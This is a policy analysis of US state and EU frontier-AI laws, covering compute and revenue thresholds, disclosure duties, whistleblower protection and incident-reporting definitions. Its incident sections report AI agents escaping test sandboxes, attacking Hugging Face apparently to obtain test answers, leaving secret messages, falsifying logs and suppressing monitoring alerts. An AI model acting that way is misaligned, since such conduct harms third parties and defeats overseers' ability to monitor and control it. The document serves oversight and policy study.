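The state laws combine compute with revenue. Any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' objections, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York originally defined large developers by compute but switched to revenue in the final version, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

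Revenue is easier to check than compute because accountants already examine it, and a revenue threshold spares companies that would struggle to afford compliance. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that had spent $5 billion of investment on training but not yet sold anything would have to make the basic disclosures but would not need a safety framework. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the act's findings, where it wrote that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

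A capability test addresses the danger more directly. The AI Act contains one, because a model above its 10²⁵ threshold is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities." A developer can contest the presumption but bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10²⁴ operations. The states have no equivalent, so their officials can't add a dangerous small model or exempt a harmless large one.

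Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using capability as the main trigger. If finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. The ability may also be hard to identify until training is over, which is too late for duties that should apply during training. Having officials run the tests, as under Trump's June 2026 order, would reduce the problem of developers avoiding the search. But those tests are classified, so a developer can't run them on its own model to find out whether it will be covered.

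An alternative proposal is to regulate companies instead of models. Its sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The developer's duties could extend to risks that no single model creates, such as the theft of a valuable training method, sabotage by an employee, or many small models working together. Proponents also expect the trigger to need less frequent revision, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do.

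Outsiders can partly check this kind of trigger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, which gives a rough idea of their spending even when nobody knows how they divide it among models. However, the sample text covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, and a large technology company could argue for years about which of its projects qualify. A spending test would also miss a developer that used distillation to build a capable model cheaply.

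States would probably benefit most from adding a spending test as an alternative to the revenue threshold. This would cover well-funded start-ups without affecting small companies, and developers would still know in advance whether they were covered. It would not address distilled models, which need a clause like the one New York dropped.

### How governments can update the numbers

The EU can change its threshold without passing a new statute. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the period.

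The Commission had not used this power by 27 July 2026, when the consolidated text still set the threshold at 10²⁵. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Some researchers have recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. One difficulty is that frequent changes make it harder for companies to know which rules will apply to a model they have already started training.

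It is unclear whether the compute threshold should rise with the frontier. Regulators should raise it as training runs grow if the purpose is to watch the newest and least understood models. But if they want to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, the growth of other companies' models doesn't matter, and more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. California chose the first purpose when it told its Department of Technology to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier."

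An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with annual advice from the Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027. The department has to favor definitions that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict. Developers know the compute total early, but outsiders can't easily verify it. Last year's revenue is easy to verify but reveals little about the model now in training.

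New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department can add reporting requirements, but the 10²⁶ threshold is in the statute, so changing it would almost certainly require a new bill. The department's first recommendations are due in January 2028, and the Illinois agency's are due by January 2029.

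A California bill introduced in January 2027 and moving at SB 53's pace would apply from January 2028. On the current trend, frontier training runs would be about five times larger by then. By the time Illinois receives its first recommendation, they would be about 55 times larger than when the governor signed the act. The revenue threshold will limit the harm, since small companies that cross 10²⁶ will face only the lighter duties. The EU has no revenue threshold for its systemic-risk duties, which makes it more urgent for the Commission to use its unused power.

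## Disclosure duties and whistleblower protection

A developer that crosses a state's compute threshold mainly has to disclose information. SB 53 requires a safety framework, a transparency report with each new model, and a confidential summary to the state of the risks of using models inside the company, including unreleased ones.

| Disclosure | Who owes it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
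| Safety framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026, with a review at least once a year | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All developers above 10²⁶ operations; the large ones must add risk summaries | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Internal-use summary | The same large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |

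### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it manages models that get around oversight inside the company. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it must then do what it described. It can weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

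In the transparency report, a large developer must summarize the results of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer must publish a report when it makes a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one.

That gap turned out to matter in July 2026, when experimental models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The internal-use summary only partly fills the gap. A developer has to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, which leaves open what happens if it makes none. The summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't read them.

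SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act, one reader argued that the prohibition gives companies a reason to avoid discussing such risk. The mandatory summaries limit this problem in formal documents but not in interviews and blog posts, where saying nothing is always legally safer.

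Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted version for five years, but they don't have to file it with anyone.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The penalty clause in AGORA's copy of the act covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that skips its transparency report faces no fine under the act itself. Unless the state can punish the omission under another law, the smaller developer's duty to publish that report is close to voluntary.

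New York's RAISE Act will require much the same disclosures. The most important difference is probably that New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. The only rulemaking power SB 53 gives California's emergency office is to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. If frameworks prove too vague to check, New York can demand more detail without a new statute, but California would probably need one.

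### Why disclosure duties can start quickly

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law modeled on the California, New York and Illinois acts. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined what each provision would need in order to work. Many depended on things that don't exist yet, such as agreed methods for measuring loss of control or a body of certified assessors. Khan called transparency the "most build-ready" item because Congress could start from the frameworks and reports that the major labs already publish, and from the disclosure rules in SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

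California's legislators had also relied on existing frameworks. They let a system card, the technical document that developers usually release with a new model, count as the transparency report if it contains the required information, so a developer with good system cards had little new to write.

Khan says a disclosure duty needs defined fields, a level of detail for each, a schedule, a place to file, and someone to settle disputes over redactions. Khan also proposes that developers file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, who could check that the public version was complete. SB 53 sets a schedule and lists topics, but it doesn't specify a level of detail or appoint anyone to rule on redactions. Leaving these out probably made the law faster to pass, since agreeing on detailed specifications is the kind of work that delayed Europe's high-risk rules.

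Developers also didn't have to use the documents that legislators had in mind. Anthropic's detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied specific safeguards to specific capabilities. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development from the voluntary policy, which, according to Gallagher, was never legally binding.

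In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and European law. It said in its announcement that its older Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law requires.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises and wants stricter rules, but the incentive Gallagher describes is real. If breaking a published promise can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, sees the lack of prescribed content as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define best practices. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doubts that the companies should write them either. SB 53 could start so quickly only because it left the content to the companies, which is also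 why its requirements are thin.

### Checking what developers disclose

Checking that a public document exists takes minutes, but only the Office of Emergency Services can make the same check for internal-use summaries.

Checking whether a developer followed its framework can take from a day to many months, depending on what the developer promised. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. That reading was debatable, but anyone could see that the model's score was over the limit.

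Vaguer promises take longer to check. Google's framework commits it to running new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities." In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later said it had also run more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along, though the release doesn't prove it.

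Many promises concern internal procedure, such as who reviews a test result before release. In practice, outsiders can check these only through an investigator with a subpoena, a hired auditor or an employee willing to talk.

Checking whether a developer's claims about risk are true is harder still. Someone has to test the model, and for some risks nobody has a good test. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and so didn't need certain safeguards. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also says that it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. A government evaluator would have had the same problem. Nobody can say when claims like this could be verified, and the timing depends more on research than on legal powers.

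Developers also have a motive to find their models safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but an outsider who can't test the model has to trust that this is true.

### The first year of SB 53

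The Midas Project made its first public allegation under SB 53 six weeks after the law took effect. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when such risk was combined with long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous," but two outside analysts whom Gallagher cites found it clear. SB 53 has no quick procedure for settling such a dispute, and this one remains unresolved.

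The second allegation, in September, was simpler. In its new Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had evaluated the models, remained the foundation of its approach.

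Anyone who reads the system cards can confirm that the tiers are missing. It is less certain that OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize the assessments it made under its framework, and OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness evaluations were those assessments, at least for cyberattacks and weapons. That argument is weaker for loss of control, which, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. If the argument fails there, OpenAI either left an assessment out of the report or didn't make one that it had promised.

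If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million, a trivial sum for a company that Gallagher says investors value at $730 billion.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that state lawmakers consider it "unclear" whether AI companies are following state law. This suggests that SB 53 may be falling short, since the legislature wrote it partly to give the government timely and accurate information. OpenAI itself has called for a stronger version of the law since the July attack.

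Published research doesn't settle the question either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded companies' safety practices in general. Anthropic ranked first, while xAI, DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France) received failing grades. A company can earn a poor grade and still comply with SB 53, because following a weak framework is legal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites, counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 but found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

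California's most significant legal action so far, Attorney General Rob Bonta's 16 November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, rests on laws older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws in its caption. Unfair-competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case. But as of early December, no public action appears to have sought SB 53's own penalties. Private groups can't seek those penalties. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, relies on unfair-competition law against five developers.

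Bonta's case also suggests how long it takes to check a company's conduct from outside, even with subpoenas. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that, four months after the attack, the company had answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these claims, but if they are accurate, the state still lacked a full list of incidents when it sued.

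The attorney general's office may get better at checking whether developers comply. Hirst and Hossain, in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*, report that it plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. SB 53 let the office seek penalties from the first day, but developers' duties started before the office had the specialists to check them.

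### European enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained that power.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office's "simple request" was less simple than its title suggested. The Office expected companies to have already drafted their documentation and to have signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. It asked developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold further questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI companies in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative during the year before enforcement. That year seems to have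 given companies a second lead time, when the duties already applied but they could still correct mistakes without a fine.

The AI Office then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, which Euronews called the rules' first enforcement test in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

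On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The legal basis is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the act covers such failures. If it does not, Europe has a gap similar to the one in California's public reports, because the act's duties apply most clearly to models on the market, and some of the most serious events of 2026 involved models under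 test.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The risk of a fine that large gives a company a much stronger reason to answer questions fully.

The Commission still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November three civil-society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders for the capacity to verify developers' declarations on matters such as compute use and test results. With a 36-person evaluation unit, the Commission can send questions within weeks, but checking the answers independently will take much longer.

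### Whistleblower protection

An employee on a safety team can sometimes find out in a day what would take an investigator months, such as whether colleagues skipped a test the framework requires. Protection for people who report such violations can be mandated quickly because it needs no new institution. California's protections rely on existing courts and an existing state hotline, and they took effect on the same day as its disclosure duties.

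SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing covered employees for certain disclosures, or from using contracts or policies to prevent those disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists.

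Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing.

The rules on proof favor the employee. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

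The main criticism is that these protections cover too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final act covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." An engineer who trains models and happens to see a falsified test result may not qualify, and contractors apparently don't.

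The act preserves California's general whistleblower law for everyone else, so "illusion" is too strong. Under that law, any employee can report a suspected legal violation, including one of SB 53. It would probably protect the engineer who saw the falsified result.

General whistleblower law doesn't protect an employee who reports a serious danger that breaks no law. This matters more under SB 53 than under most safety statutes because developers write their own frameworks. If a company never promised to run a particular test, skipping it may be dangerous but legal, and only covered employees can safely report it. The less companies promise in their frameworks, the more dangers other employees can't safely report.

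Whistleblowing also depends on someone seeing the problem, understanding it and being willing to risk a career over it. If nobody comes forward, the company may be complying or its employees may be afraid. From 1 January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized information about the disclosures the office has reviewed, which should give some idea of whether employees use the law. In Europe, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool alongside its new powers.

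California could close most of the gap by extending its whistleblower protection to all of a developer's employees and contractors who report danger. That would take a short amendment and little preparation by the companies, which already have to post notices and run a reporting channel. It would also give the attorney general more potential witnesses when a company produces blog posts in response to a subpoena.

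## Incident reporting

Developers can prepare frameworks and transparency reports on a schedule, but an incident report is due only when something goes wrong, so legislators have to define in advance which incidents must be reported. That has proved much harder than setting a deadline. California's reporting duty had been in force for more than six months when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and the state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

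### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting law needs to specify what triggers a report, when it is due, who receives it, who else may see it, and what the recipient should do with it. In the table, the New York terms come from the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The Illinois terms come from *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott written before the governor signed the bill.

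| Instrument | Deadline | When the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
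| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours when an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. It must then alert whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." Companies can show that they meet this requirement by following the EU's voluntary code, which sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

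Reporting deadlines are easy to write and negotiate. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York Governor Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline and legislators negotiated it down to 72 hours. They also won the "reasonable belief" wording, so a developer can't wait for certainty before reporting. The agency that receives the reports is almost as easy to change. An earlier version of SB 53 sent reports to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and legislators later substituted the Office of Emergency Services without changing the deadline.

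A report doesn't have to contain much. California and New York require the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same four items for Illinois. Reports under the EU code also cover the chain of events, the developer's response and, eventually, the root cause.

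The three states exempt these reports from public-records requests. California's emergency office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Otherwise, lawmakers receive an annual summary with anonymized totals, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

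The rules are least detailed on what the offices receiving reports must do with them. Both offices must "review" the reports developers send, but neither reporting provision requires them to investigate, warn the victims or tell other developers about the problem. California's 94 days of lead time were apparently enough to build a reporting portal, but in August 2026, seven months after the duty began, the state was still drawing up procedures for responding to a serious report.

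### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York define the trigger in nearly the same words, and Illinois adopted California's definition. Any of four events is a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
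- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of several things, such as helping make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition virtually identical.

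Most of this definition is useless as a warning because it applies only after people have been hurt or enormous damage has been done. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the provision on weights unless the theft led to an injury. By then the government would have lost its best chance to respond. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses slightly wider wording, which covers weight theft that results in property damage and includes models below the compute threshold. But that wording only helps determine which employees the chapter protects.

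Only the provision on deception can produce a report before anyone is harmed, and it is the hardest to apply. The developer has to decide whether its model's behavior was deceptive, what an evaluation was designed to elicit, and whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The act doesn't specify a baseline for measuring that increase.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that,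 according to the state's complaint, about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), doesn't record which part of the definition he thought the incident didn't meet. The table compares the known facts with each part.

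| Kind of incident | What the facts satisfy | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Agents entered another company's systems without permission | No known theft of a frontier model's weights, and no known injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A cyberattack with no human direction, by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
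| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of the agents | No known injury |
| Deception of the developer | Agents left each other secret messages and falsified some of their activity logs | Whether the exception for evaluations applies, and whether catastrophic risk materially increased |

The attack clearly falls outside the first three kinds, but it may fall under the provision on deception. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior," meaning the use of deception to subvert the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. It did not ask the agents to deceive OpenAI or attack an outside company, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

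The outcome then depends on whether the agents' conduct demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk." Hundreds of agents had attacked a real company for days without human direction, which is the type of conduct the act lists in its definition of catastrophic risk. But OpenAI's representative told the hearing that the test conditions, including the reduced safeguards, did not represent normal use of its models, and the damage was small. A reasonable official could have decided either way. Snow spoke before late August, when outside investigators published their findings on the falsified logs, so he may not have known about the strongest evidence of deception. The agency has not publicly changed its position since.

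Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. Its representative told the same hearing that an outside contractor had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and that Claude had used the connection to get into three organizations' systems. By this description, Claude didn't deceive Anthropic or break through its controls, and nobody was hurt, so the incidents don't meet any part of the definition. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the reporting duty may not cover it.

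New York's and Illinois's reporting duties don't begin until January 2027. If they had applied in July, the result would have depended on the same dispute about deception, but the deadline would have started differently. On 10 August, 20 days after OpenAI's announcement, its representative said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings and that the company could not yet classify the attack legally. Under SB 53, a developer in that position can argue that it hasn't yet discovered a critical safety incident, so its 15 days haven't started. Delay would be harder to defend under the New York and Illinois laws, because the developer would have to argue that it hadn't learned enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred.

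New York's law had a wider reporting trigger for a few months. The text that Hochul signed in December 2025, and that legislators repealed in March 2026, covered critical failures of technical controls and models autonomously doing things no user had requested, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. In the final deal, legislators kept a short deadline and gave up the wider trigger. That was a bad trade for an event like this one, because OpenAI voluntarily disclosed it within days, and the state needed a right to be told more than it needed a short deadline.

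The EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, fits the facts best because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself and sets a five-day deadline. But the AI Act, the law behind the code, does not mention cyberattacks as such in its general definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental-rights law. Legal experts have pointed out that the act may also not cover models under test. The argument for coverage is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that took part in the attack, than for the unreleased model that worked alongside it. Any reports the Commission received from OpenAI and Anthropic were evidently incomplete, because in November it was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been.

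### California's response

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that the state had not meant SB 53 to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company." This defense is less convincing for this attack than it would be for phishing emails sent to OpenAI's staff, because the company's own models carried out the attack and the act names unsupervised cyberattacks as a source of catastrophic risk.

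Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that the act left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. A very serious cyberattack might still cause less than a billion dollars in damage. She added that the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. This is likely true, given how little an SB 53 report has to contain, but it leaves the state dependent on companies' willingness to publish. Snow acknowledged that everything the state knew about the summer's incidents came from voluntary disclosure, and said his office was reconsidering the thresholds.

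On 21 August, OpenAI also asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The request included stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security.

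SB 53 does not exempt models that are still being tested, and its reporting form covers internal use. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model partway through training might not count yet. OpenAI's amendment would settle this. The new definition of an incident would matter more, because it would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably Anthropic's three incidents, whether or not anyone was hurt.

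OpenAI's wording would still miss some useful warnings. The day before it announced the Hugging Face attack, the company disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's definition probably wouldn't cover this, because posting there probably doesn't compromise anyone's confidential information. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes an early October report by OpenAI that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The definition wouldn't cover that either, because no third party was involved. The existing provision on deception might cover it if the agents' methods were deceptive and the risk was great enough, because the agents were doing ordinary work and not taking a test. Since reports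 are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session, and no amendment to the definition appears to have passed. Governor Newsom did sign SB 813, a separate bill on independent safety assessments (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). In late October, lawmakers questioned AI executives at another hearing and called for further safeguards (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). If they introduce an amendment in January 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, although a two-thirds vote in each house could make it effective immediately.

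Attorney General Rob Bonta used older laws instead. His office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. The state argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance because it could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable," according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

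The state's complaint alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 of them public. If that is right, the public didn't know about about two-thirds of the incidents until an investigation revealed them. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke SB 53, because a loss of control that injures nobody is usually not reportable, but it does suggest that a narrow definition of a reportable incident leaves out a lot.

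### The federal law on cyber incidents

Congress has already tried to write a reporting law for a fast-changing technical field with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. The law gives companies in sectors such as energy, water and finance 72 hours to report a significant cyberattack once they reasonably believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

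Congress wrote those deadlines into the statute but left the harder questions of which companies and attacks the law would cover largely to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The duty could not begin until CISA answered them in a regulation. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organizations. Many companies objected that the definitions were too broad. The final rule was due in October 2025, but CISA missed that date. In March 2026, four years after the act passed, companies still had no duty to report under it.

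California avoided this delay by defining a reportable incident in the statute. SB 53's reporting duty took effect less than a year after the bill's introduction. But the legislature had to settle the definition in one session, while the industry pushed for a narrower law, and it gave no agency the power to widen the definition later. CIRCIA's approach was slower but would have let CISA adjust the definition as attacks changed.

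New York may be able to combine the two. Its definition is in the statute, so the duty can start on time in January 2027, and its Department of Financial Services has rulemaking power. A court might have to decide whether that power extends to events outside the statutory definition. If the power does extend that far, New York could require reports of attacks like the one on Hugging Face without waiting for its legislature.

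CIRCIA also puts the duty to report on the victim, whereas the AI laws put it on the developer whose model caused the harm. Each approach misses some information. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion within days but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI could identify the agents but didn't connect them to the attack until after Hugging Face had shut it down. A government that received both reports could have matched them and checked whether other companies had suffered similar attacks.

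### Broad and narrow triggers

The usual objection to a broad trigger is that officials will receive too many trivial reports. Developers' lawyers will report anything doubtful to avoid a fine, and an official who has read 200 harmless reports may skim the next one. Broad triggers can also discourage engineers from recording problems that the company would then have to report.

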